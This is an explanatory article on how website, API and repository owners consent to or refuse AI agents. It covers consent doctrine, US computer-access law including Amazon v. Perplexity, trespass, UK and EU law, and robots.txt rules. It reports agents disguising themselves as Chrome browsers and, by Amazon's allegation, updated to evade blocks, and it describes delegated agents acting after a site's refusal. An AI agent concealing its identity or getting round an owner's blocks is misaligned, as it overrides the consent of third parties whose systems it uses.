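# Third-party consent to AI agents: how owners of websites, APIs and code repositories permit or refuse them

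## The parties and what counts as consent

Third-party consent to AI agents is the permission that the owner of a website, an online service or a code repository gives or refuses to software acting there for somebody else. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps by searching, clicking, filling in fields and running commands. The person who set the task has agreed to this, but usually nobody has asked the owners of the systems the agent uses.

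Suppose a florist tells an agent to get her broken label printer working again. The agent reads the manufacturer's public product page to find out which power supply fits and orders one through her account at an online shop. It reports that the old one overheated, using a fault form on the importer's website. It also finds a wrong setting for her model in the free driver software she uses and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers can accept or decline.

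The florist is the user, the person who gives the agent its task. She is also its principal, a person or organisation whose instructions an agent carries out. The developer is the company that makes the agent. The deployer is whoever sets it running and configures what it may do. The owner controls the system the agent acts on.

| Step | Owner | User | Deployer | Developer | What changes for the owner |
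|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the product page | Printer manufacturer | Florist | Agent company, whose own servers fetch the page | Agent company | Nothing, apart from serving one more page |
| Ordering the part | Online shop | Florist, as account holder | Florist, who lets the agent drive her logged-in browser | Agent company | An order, a payment and a parcel to send |
| Reporting the fault | Importer | Florist | Florist | Agent company | A message that an employee has to read |
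| Opening the pull request | Maintainers of the driver project | Florist, as account holder on the code-hosting site | Florist | Agent company | A proposal that a volunteer has to review |

The order, the report and the pull request are state-changing actions, meaning that each alters the owner's system or reaches a person. None of the four owners instructed the agent, and each may be unaware that an agent was there.

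### What reaches the owner

A visit to a web page begins when a program sends a server an HTTP request, a short message that specifies the address of the content to return. The server sends back the page or an error. The request normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software that sent it, such as a version of the Chrome browser. The sender can write anything in that line.

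An API (application programming interface) is a set of addresses and message formats that an owner provides for programs rather than people. A program calling an API often attaches an access token, a long string of characters showing that somebody has granted it access. Login cookies serve a similar purpose in a browser. After a person signs in, the site sends the browser a long number, which the browser sends back with each later request. The legal scholar Orin Kerr (2016) likens that number to a temporary password in *Norms of Computer Trespass*.

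When the florist's agent drives her own browser, the shop's server receives requests from a known customer who appears to be using Chrome. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default for 21 of them. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's together with home or local internet addresses, and only seven published stable strings and address ranges that an owner could check. The index relies on public documents rather than tests, so some of the 21 may disclose AI use without documenting it. Some concealment is deliberate, though. According to the law firm Shumaker, Amazon's dispute with the developer Perplexity arose partly from Perplexity's decision not to send a string identifying its shopping agent.

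### The elements of consent

The main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its central offence is access "without authorization", which the statute does not define. Grimmelmann (2016), in *Consenting to Computer Use*, reads the phrase as a reference to the owner's consent. On his account, no conduct is unauthorised in itself, so wiping a company's hard drive could be vandalism by a prankster or routine work by the company's IT contractor.

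Consent to the use of a computer differs from most other consent in its timing. A patient or a householder can often answer a request when it comes, but a website's owner is absent when visitors arrive. She sets up the software beforehand and leaves some signs of what she allows. Her consent is therefore prospective, and visitors have to work out how far it extends. Grimmelmann illustrates the problem with an 1871 Alabama case in which a storekeeper left a box of matches on the counter for customers to light their pipes, and a man named Mitchum took the whole box. The court upheld his larceny conviction. Leaving the matches out would have been pointless if customers could not take one, or if a single customer could take them all.

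The power to consent belongs to the owner or to someone the owner has given it to. For instance, a web hosting company owns the servers, but each site's operator decides who may use the site. In the florist's case, both the code-hosting company and the driver's maintainers have a say over the pull request. A machine cannot consent. An Australian bank customer closed his account, then withdrew money from a cash machine that he knew would still pay out. He argued that the machine had consented, and he lost. By the same reasoning, a server's acceptance of an agent's request does not by itself show that the server's owner agrees.

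The florist can give permission only for what she controls. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on users' rights to act through software, says that when she authorises an agent she should know which agent it is, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, what it may do, and which actions need separate confirmation. This list covers only her side of the arrangement. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) argues that her permission should also largely determine whether the agent may deal with the shop, a position that many shops reject.

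Consent also applies to particular actions. The importer's form is there for people to report faults, so sending a thousand test messages through it goes beyond what the importer has permitted. In the classic computer case, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm in 1988 that entered machines partly through a mail program that anyone on the internet was free to use. Grimmelmann argues that any reasonable user would have understood that the program was for sending mail, not installing worms. Agents make the scope of permission harder to track because one instruction can lead to dealings with several parties. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of thirty experts, describes an agent that shares a user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, while the first restaurant keeps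 the address. Similarly, if the florist's shop is out of stock, her agent may turn to a second shop that she never had in mind and whose terms she has never seen.

Whoever gives consent can easily forget to say how long it lasts. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how eight production agents handle authorisation. It showed, on three agent systems, that permission a user had properly given could be exploited after the circumstances had changed. Matching permissions more closely to specific actions reduced this risk but did not eliminate it. The study concerns users' consent, but an owner who issues an access token with no expiry date creates the same risk.

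Whether consent counts can also depend on what the owner knew when giving it. Consent obtained by deception may not count in law, but not every mistake voids consent. No court would undo permission to enter a building because the owner had the wrong day of the week in mind. Grimmelmann gives the example of employees who copy their firm's database for a competitor. The firm told them to use the database but did not know why they wanted it, and US courts have split over whether such use is unauthorised. He says that deciding which mistakes are serious enough to void consent is a policy choice. Whether a shop's consent is valid when it mistakes an agent for the florist herself is the same kind of choice.

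An owner's withdrawal of consent works only if the visitor learns of it, since no one can knowingly violate a withdrawal they haven't heard of. Kerr argues that once an owner tells an account holder that the account is closed, permission ends even if the password still works. He cites a system administrator who resigned but kept using a back-door account that his former employer had neglected to shut. An appeals court held that his authority had ended with his job. With agents, notice may have to pass through more than one of them. Jenkins and colleagues note that when one agent has handed part of a task to another, the second may carry on after consent is withdrawn as if it still stood.

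### Public pages and password gates

Consent is express when the owner states it and implied when a reasonable person would infer it from her actions. Grimmelmann contrasts three cases. In the first, a host tells her guest to feel free to use her computer, which is express consent. In the second, a woman leaves her laptop open in a café while she goes to the restroom, and a stranger starts reading her email. He has no consent, because leaving a laptop unattended does not express any. In the third, a woman puts up a public website that takes a postcode and tells visitors whether to bring an umbrella. Her consent is implied, because internet users understand building such a site as an invitation to use it, even without written permission.

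Access to the laptop is refused unless allowed, and Grimmelmann takes this as the starting point for all computers. Publishing a website is a way of allowing access, so in practice a public page is open to visitors unless the owner refuses them. Kerr reaches a similar result from the norms of physical trespass. Everyone knows that entering a stranger's house requires an invitation, and that an unlocked shop door during business hours is one. He argues that the web resembles the shop, or even a public square, because a web server by default answers any request from anyone, whether a person or a program.

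Kerr argues that authentication reverses the default. When a site uses a check, such as a password, to verify that the visitor is the particular person with a right to enter, access is refused unless allowed. He regards lesser obstacles as "speed bumps" that leave the page open to the public. These include terms of use, blocks on particular internet addresses and, though he finds it a close case, the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. He is arguing about what should be a crime, and he points out that owners can still sue under contract law.

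The two scholars disagree about *Craigslist v. 3Taps*, a 2013 case about a company that copied classified advertisements from the Craigslist website. Craigslist told the company by letter to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The company switched to new addresses, and the court found its access unauthorised. Kerr thinks the judge was wrong, because a site that publishes to the world cannot shut out one reader merely by saying so. Grimmelmann replies that this treats two questions as one. Craigslist had refused, so the company had no *factual* consent. The question of *legal* consent is whether a court should still treat the owner as having agreed because the site is open to everybody else, and he finds both answers plausible. The distinction is useful to anyone running an agent, such as the florist, who can often find out whether an owner has refused but may not know whether the refusal has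 legal force until a court rules on it.

Kerr would say that an account holder's permission to pass a password gate extends to a helper who acts on the holder's behalf. He gave an assistant the password to a Gmail account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and he regards her access as his own. By contrast, a man who secretly bought a login from a customer's employee and used it for his own ends was in the same position as a thief. In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), Kerr applied the same test to AI agents. He also doubted that every account requirement marks off a private space, since many shops use accounts to track customers, target advertisements or work out postage.

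### Wishes, contracts and barriers

An owner who wants to control agents can state a wish, make a contract or put up a technical barrier. A wish is a one-sided statement, such as a notice on a page, a letter, or a line in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated visitors should not access. It cannot block access, but it is evidence of what the owner consents to, and Grimmelmann stresses that an owner's words can limit consent even where they form no contract. A contract needs the other side's agreement, typically through terms of service, and gives the owner a legal claim if the other side breaks it. A barrier, such as a password gate or an address block, can stop a request regardless of what the sender has read or agreed to.

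Any of these can exist without the others, and they can conflict. Grimmelmann imagines a forum for model-car collectors with terms that bar anyone under eighteen. Its sign-up page lets a fifteen-year-old register with their true year of birth, and for five years the owner takes no action against tens of thousands of underage members. He concludes that the owner's conduct amounts to consent despite her terms.

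Passing a barrier also leaves open what an agent may do with its access. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent to terms, gives the example of an agent that calls another agent's data-analysis service. Authentication settles whether the caller may run the analysis, but a contract has to settle whether the caller may keep the results, combine them across several principals or pass them to a third agent.

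A barrier can also be a poor guide to what an owner wants. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online merchants are for shopping agents, reports that one large network's default for new domains is now to block bots it classifies as agents from pages that carry advertisements. The operator of a site that blocks agents this way may never have considered whether to admit them.

### Why agents strain older practice

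The older signals developed around two kinds of visitor: a person with a browser, and a crawler, which fetches many pages automatically with no user waiting for a particular one. An agent reading the printer manufacturer's page makes a user-triggered fetch, a request that software sends because somebody has just asked for something. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, observes that these agents fetch a page on demand for one user, as a browser does, but pass it to software instead of showing it to the user. Owners who have separate rules for readers and crawlers must decide which apply to agents. This question is no longer marginal. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites network data in which crawling triggered by users' actions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

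Agents also work inside accounts, which crawlers rarely enter. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that take over a browser in which the user has already signed in, or that use login cookies the user has supplied. The password gate that Kerr relies on then lets the agent through as it would the user, and the site owner cannot tell from the login that an agent is acting.

Finally, agents take actions such as placing orders and filing reports, often with nobody watching. In Grimmelmann's account, an absent owner relies on visitors to work out what she allows from her words and her software. When an agent acts alone, the user may never see the owner's notice. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no way to take part once a task had started. Some others pause for the user's approval before risky steps such as payments. *Delegation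 Rights* proposes requiring such a pause before legally binding submissions and before messages that materially affect third parties. The florist would still be the one giving approval. For the importer's employee who reads the fault report, the proposal offers disclosure, logs and someone to hold accountable, but no chance to refuse beforehand.

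## Whose permission computer-access law requires

The florist has agreed to her agent's order at the online shop, but the shop may not have. In the United States, the CFAA is the main law on whether her agreement is enough. It is a criminal statute that also lets private parties sue. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an alert from the law firm Cooley, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond it, and thereby obtained information. The computer must be "protected", which covers almost any machine connected to the internet, and the loss must be at least $5,000 within a year.

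When an AI agent accesses a computer, it is unclear whether the access was by the user, who gave the instruction, or the developer, whose model chose each click. A court has to settle that before it can ask whose authorisation that party needed. Courts had said very little about access before agents arrived, though they had often addressed authorisation.

### The rules before agents

In 2008 a start-up called Power Ventures offered to bring people's social-network accounts together on one site. Users gave Power their Facebook passwords, and it used their accounts to send their friends invitations to join. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power continued from other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power violated the Computer Fraud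 and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing after the letter. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' permission was enough.

The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and turns up at the bank with a shotgun. After the bank throws him out, the key gives him no right to come back, because he needs his friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building. The judges also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied the *Power Ventures* rule to AI agents before 2026.

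The Supreme Court considered what the statute means by authorisation in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database for his job, but not for this purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that depends on whether a person may enter a given part of a computer, whatever their motive. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. They left open whether a contract or written policy can bar access, or only a technical barrier can. This matters for agents because many owners refuse them only in their terms of service.

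The owner's position is weaker when nothing restricts access to the pages. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to sell employers information about their own staff, and sued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, ruling before any trial, concluded that the words "without authorization" probably do not apply to pages that anyone can read without logging in. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The two sides then agreed to a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

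On these precedents, the florist's agent could read the manufacturer's public product page with little legal risk. It could also order through her account until the shop objected. After that, the developer would risk liability even if the florist had given permission, at least if a court treated the developer as the one entering the account. The judges in *Power Ventures* assumed, with little explanation, that Power itself entered Facebook's computers.

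### Amazon's objections to Comet

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI feature that the courts call the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions for the next step. The Assistant then carries out that step in the browser. On the facts before the appeals court, only the user's machine exchanged messages with Amazon. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity also said users' login details stayed on their own devices.

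Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon's complaint describes an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", that placed orders through Amazon accounts Perplexity itself managed. Amazon says it first detected Comet in its store in August 2025. It tried to block the Assistant technically, and it alleges that Perplexity released new versions of the browser to avoid detection.

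The two companies also disagreed about disclosure. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay within the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet instead sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not tell the Assistant from a customer. Amazon raised this with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, according to HaystackID, an electronic-evidence company. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer sent a formal demand to stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder using "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity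 AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Perplexity published a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation".

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. This is a temporary order made before trial when the party asking is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. She reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Yona (2026), in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, identifies this reasoning as the core of her decision. It closely follows *Power Ventures*. The order barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts and required the company to destroy its copies of the data they had collected there.

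The injunction never took effect. Judge Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it while considering Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). In April, EFF, a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined. The same month, News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade association for publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

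### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy close to the one about the bank, in which the user might be handing Perplexity a key that it then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He said, in remarks that Stockopedia carried, that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On 4 August 2026, he and two other judges unanimously rejected the key analogy and cancelled the injunction. They held that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, and they did not decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary.

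WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the panel took "access" to mean entering a computer system, as the Supreme Court had in *Van Buren*. The panel found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers, since only the user's browser requested and received pages. It also found that Perplexity did not enter by using the Assistant as its instrument. Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, but in the judges' view the user entered, with the Assistant's help.

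The judges did not treat the Assistant itself as the one accessing the computer. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and they read that word to mean a person or a company. They wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

The panel distinguished *Power Ventures*, the obvious precedent against this result, because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case, was a closer match. It involved a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the judge found that the extension's maker had not accessed Facebook's computers. Ropes & Gray point out that the Assistant does more than that extension, because it acts on the site as well as reading it. The panel thought this mattered less than the fact that no traffic passed directly between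 Perplexity and Amazon.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit under the CFAA, because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity's conduct violated the CFAA, the customers who sent the Assistant shopping might be guilty of aiding the violation, and the panel was unwilling to read an anti-hacking law in a way that could make people criminals for using their own accounts.

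Amazon's argument under the Californian act, the CDAFA, failed for the same reason. The panel accepted that the act defines access more broadly and covers people who cause access as well as those who gain it, but held that the user was the one doing so.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the judges considered this harm abstract. Amazon's expert also could not fully reproduce the alleged security risks. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

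The panel limited its ruling to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far, and said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents. It acknowledged that a developer might itself be accessing a website if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists the points the judges did not need to decide, including whether Perplexity acted without authorisation and whether Amazon had suffered $5,000 of loss. In a footnote, the panel preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Federal courts outside the Ninth Circuit are free to disagree with the ruling.

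*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law. In the western states, a user's permission is still not enough if the developer itself accesses a site's accounts after the owner has told it to stop. The August ruling changed who counts as the visitor, which in Comet's case is a customer with her own account.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon had argued that the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper, proceeding by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Someone who types "buy me a power supply" does not choose which result to open or which button to press. Suppose Perplexity instead employed people to take remote control of customers' computers and do their shopping. No Perplexity machine would contact Amazon directly, yet many people would say that Perplexity's staff had accessed Amazon's site. On this view, a developer can pass the panel's test by routing traffic through the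 customer's laptop while making every decision in its own data centre, even though the visit is the same for the shop either way.

Amazon's strongest textual argument comes from the Californian statute, because Perplexity's instructions at least partly cause each request. The panel answers briefly that the user is the one who causes the access.

Perplexity's comparison of the Assistant to autofill, which enters a customer's address in a form, understates what the Assistant does, because autofill does not choose a product. Kerr's view that a helper who acts for an account holder shares the holder's permission is a better answer. His test would lead to the panel's result for Comet even if Perplexity did enter Amazon's computers, because it entered for the customer. The test would also cover the imagined remote shoppers. But it conflicts with *Power Ventures*, and a three-judge panel cannot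 overrule an earlier decision of its own court.

On 18 August, Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The case then returned to Judge Chesney, and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the Ninth Circuit something that conflicted with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. She writes that Amazon now leans on contract law rather than hacking law, both in this case and in its block of Meta's Muse assistant, which it announced at about the same time.

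The accusation is unproven, but the servers' role was central to the appeal. If Amazon could show that the servers had contacted its own, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis. HaystackID notes that records of what an agent did may be split between the user's device and the AI company, so an owner may need a lawsuit to find out how an agent works. Amazon can demand such records from Perplexity, which is a defendant. An owner that sued only the AI company's customer would have to seek them from the company even though it was not a party to the case.

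### Three designs

If the florist's agent runs in her own browser and takes its instructions from the developer's servers, the August ruling applies almost directly. She is the one accessing the shop, and she has an account there. In the western states, the developer faces little risk under the CFAA, even if it knows that the shop objects. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. It also advises them to ask who ultimately controls what the tool does, since the judges left open a different result where the developer has more control.

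Other agents use a browser on the developer's machines. The florist sends her request, a computer in a data centre signs in to the shop with her details, and she sees the finished order. The developer could still argue that its agent is her tool. But its server would be sending requests to the shop, and Ropes & Gray describe the absence of such requests as decisive in Comet's case. A court could well find that the developer had accessed the account. If so, her permission would not be enough under *Power Ventures* once the shop had told the developer to stop.

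The same design carries less risk when the agent reads the printer manufacturer's product page. The developer's server still makes the visit, but the page is public, so under *hiQ* the visit probably needs no authorisation. "Buy with Pro", as Amazon describes it, would be harder to defend than either, because the orders went through accounts that Perplexity managed and Perplexity could not say that each customer was using her own account.

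Suppose instead that the florist tells an agent in January to reorder labels whenever she runs low, and it places an order one night in June. If the agent runs on her computer, the traffic looks the same as in Comet's case. But her part in the visit is much smaller, because she gave no direction that night. The shop may also have banned agents in April without her noticing. The CFAA requires intentional access, and she did intend orders at that shop. It is harder to say that she intended a visit to another shop that the agent found when the first had sold out.

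The panel acknowledged that cases involving more autonomous agents could have different facts. But autonomy does not automatically make the developer responsible, because an agent can act with as little direction from its developer as from its user. If a court decided that neither the user nor the developer had intentionally accessed the second shop, nobody would be liable under the CFAA, because the panel has ruled out treating the agent itself as the one accessing the shop. The shop could still block the agent or rely on other law.

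### What the ruling means for users

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision. He had complained earlier, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, that Judge Chesney ignored the case's novel feature: an agent acts as the user's delegate instead of merely collecting data. He thought the appeals court replaced a bad precedent with a better one, although some had hoped it would reject *Power Ventures* outright and it did not. EFF called the conclusion legally and technically right because users operate the tool.

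Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, was less sure that the ruling settled much. He compares it with two older disputes over who performs an act online. In *Cablevision*, a company ran a remote video recorder, and the court held that its customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), the court held a software maker, RMG, liable over a program that, as Goldman understands the facts, ticket brokers used to buy seats quickly. RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Goldman thinks one could reconcile these cases by saying a provider becomes the responsible party once it helps enough. But no court has said how much help is enough, and he expects inconsistent rulings and expensive defences.

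He also asks how the decision affects users. If the user is the one accessing the site, a site owner with a grievance has reason to pursue the user. Mike Masnick, a technology writer whom HaystackID cites, predicts demand letters and civil claims like those the recording industry once brought against its own listeners.

Such a claim looks weak under the CFAA at first, because the customer has permission to use her account and, under *Power Ventures*, a breach of terms is not enough by itself. The claim might be stronger if the owner had told her directly that she could no longer use an agent to access the account. A court would then have to decide whether that notice ended her authorization to enter that way or only restated a rule about conduct once inside, a question *Van Buren* left open. Contract claims avoid this difficulty, and the panel points owners towards them in its footnote.

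Goldman argues that if every site could make its wishes legally binding, ordinary people would have to research their permission before each visit or risk a lawsuit. But he also notes that Amazon had made its refusal clear, and that server operators need some power to turn visitors away, if only to stop attacks. He adds that operators given such a power tend to claim too much.

### Loss and trespass to chattels

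An owner who proves unauthorised access under the CFAA must still prove loss. The statute counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, and in *Power Ventures* the hours that Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding to the intrusion were enough to pass the $5,000 threshold. Amazon makes a similar claim about the expense of tracking and blocking Comet. In *Van Buren*, however, the Supreme Court remarked that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. It is unsettled how far that remark limits claims for staff time, and the August panel did not address the question. Even if staff time counts, a small shop that spends an afternoon dealing with one unwanted agent would not reach the threshold.

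The panel also left tort claims open. An owner's most likely claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge collected listings from several auction sites so that shoppers could compare them. Its software queried eBay about 100,000 times a day and continued through other addresses after eBay blocked it. These queries made up at most about 1.5 per cent of the requests eBay received. A federal judge in California still granted an injunction, partly because he expected that other companies would do the same if he refused, and that together they could slow or crash eBay's system.

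Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court set a stricter requirement. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel told him to stop and tried to block him, but he evaded the block by sending from different computers. The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three because his messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their working, and did not threaten to. It did not count the time that employees spent reading the messages, or that the company spent trying to stop them, as an injury to the machines.

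Staff time can therefore count as loss under the CFAA even when it can't support a trespass claim in California. This matters most when an agent's actions take up people's time but place almost no load on computers. If the importer's employee loses an hour to a pointless fault report from an agent, the importer has no trespass claim under *Hamidi*, even if it had asked agents to stay away. An owner facing heavy traffic has a stronger case. One agent buying one power supply doesn't burden a large shop, but the reasoning in *eBay* allows a judge to consider what would happen if many developers sent agents in the same way, provided that the threat to the system is real.

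### British and European law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The defendant's own machine does not have to contact the target. A developer whose servers send instructions to a customer's browser arguably causes that browser to perform a function, so a British court might find it harder than the Ninth Circuit did to excuse the developer.

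Access is unauthorised under the Act when the person gaining it is not entitled to control access of that kind and lacks consent from someone who is. For a shop's customer accounts, the person entitled to control access is most naturally the shop, so a customer's permission would protect the developer only if the shop had allowed customers to let others in. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer knew it lacked consent, and a letter like the one Amazon sent would be strong evidence of that. The Act requires no minimum loss, but it creates only criminal offences, so an owner cannot sue under it.

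British courts, like American ones, have limited implied consent to its evident purpose. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who sent some five million emails to a former employer was charged under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 with unauthorised modification rather than unauthorised access. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary email but not to a flood meant to disrupt the system.

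The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access "without right". It defines the phrase as conduct that the system's owner or another holder of rights in it has not authorised, or that national law does not permit. A user could argue that they hold such rights and can therefore authorise an agent's access, but it is uncertain whether a customer with an account has rights in any part of a shop's system.

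The directive is narrower than the British Act in that it requires member states to punish such access only where the offender infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. The preamble adds that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. Member states may go further. Where a country has not, an agent that signs in with the florist's own password has arguably infringed no security measure, even if the shop's terms forbid agents. A developer that altered its agent to get past a block would have a weaker defence.

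## Stating permission in robots.txt and similar files

An owner can tell agents in advance what she allows by publishing a permission file, a machine-readable statement of what automated visitors may do, at an address their software is programmed to check. The oldest such file is robots.txt, which Martijn Koster proposed in 1994 for the crawlers of early search engines. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) formalized it as RFC 9309, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

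Many owners now use robots.txt to address AI companies. Many AI services publish their bots' user-agent strings so that owners can restrict those bots (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*). According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, about 13 per cent of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had rules for AI crawlers.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The file must be named robots.txt and sit at the top level of a site, and each subdomain needs its own copy. The maintainers of the florist's printer driver cannot publish one for their project because the code-hosting company controls the top level of its site.

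A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group names one or more crawlers, then lists rules that allow or disallow addresses beginning with a given path. A crawler combines the rules from all groups that name it. If none do, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group either, no rules apply.

The crawler compares each rule in its group with the address to be fetched, starting from the first character, and follows the longest matching rule. If an "allow" rule and a "disallow" rule are equivalent, it should follow the "allow" rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the address.

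Suppose the online shop publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/

User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /support/
Allow: /support/manuals/
```

GPTBot, which collects pages for training OpenAI's models, has no group here, so it follows the group marked with an asterisk. Claude-User, which fetches pages when someone asks Anthropic's assistant Claude a question, follows the group that names it.

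| Path | GPTBot | Claude-User |
|---|---|---|
| /support/fault-form | May fetch: no rule in its group matches | May not fetch: /support/ matches |
| /support/manuals/lp40 | May fetch: no rule in its group matches | May fetch: /support/manuals/ is the longer match |
| /checkout/ | May not fetch: /checkout/ matches | May fetch: its group has no rule about the checkout |

The last row would probably surprise the shop's owner, who meant to keep every bot out of the checkout. A crawler with its own group ignores the general one, so she would have to repeat the checkout line under Claude-User.

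A site owner cannot use robots.txt to let agents read about a power supply but not buy it. Each rule can only allow or disallow an address. If the "Buy" button sends the order to the same address as the product page, no rule can separate the two, because the format doesn't distinguish between reading an address and submitting something to it. If orders go through /checkout/, the owner can disallow that path, but then agents may not read the delivery charges there either. She also cannot accept only the orders that the customer has confirmed, or allow only one fault report a day.

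If the server answers a request for robots.txt with an error in the 400s, such as "not found" or "forbidden", the crawler may treat the file as missing and fetch anything on the site. If the server answers with an error in the 500s, which means that the server itself has failed, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the failure lasts a long time, for example 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

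If an owner blocks a bot from a whole site, including robots.txt, the bot's request for that file will often return a "forbidden" error. Under the standard, that error leaves the bot free to try any page. If it later arrives from an internet address that the block does not cover, it will have no instruction to stay out. Anthropic warns owners that blocking its bots by internet address may not reliably opt them out, because the bots then cannot read robots.txt.

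A refusal in robots.txt may not take effect immediately. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file, though they should not normally use that copy for more than 24 hours. OpenAI says its search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change to the file.

Koster and colleagues write that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization," and they tell owners who need to keep visitors out to use a security measure such as a password. They also point out that listing a private path in robots.txt reveals it to everyone.

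### Fetches that a user asked for

The robots.txt standard addresses "automatic clients known as crawlers" and gives the example of a search engine following links from page to page. AI companies disagree about whether an agent that fetches a page for a waiting user should also obey the file.

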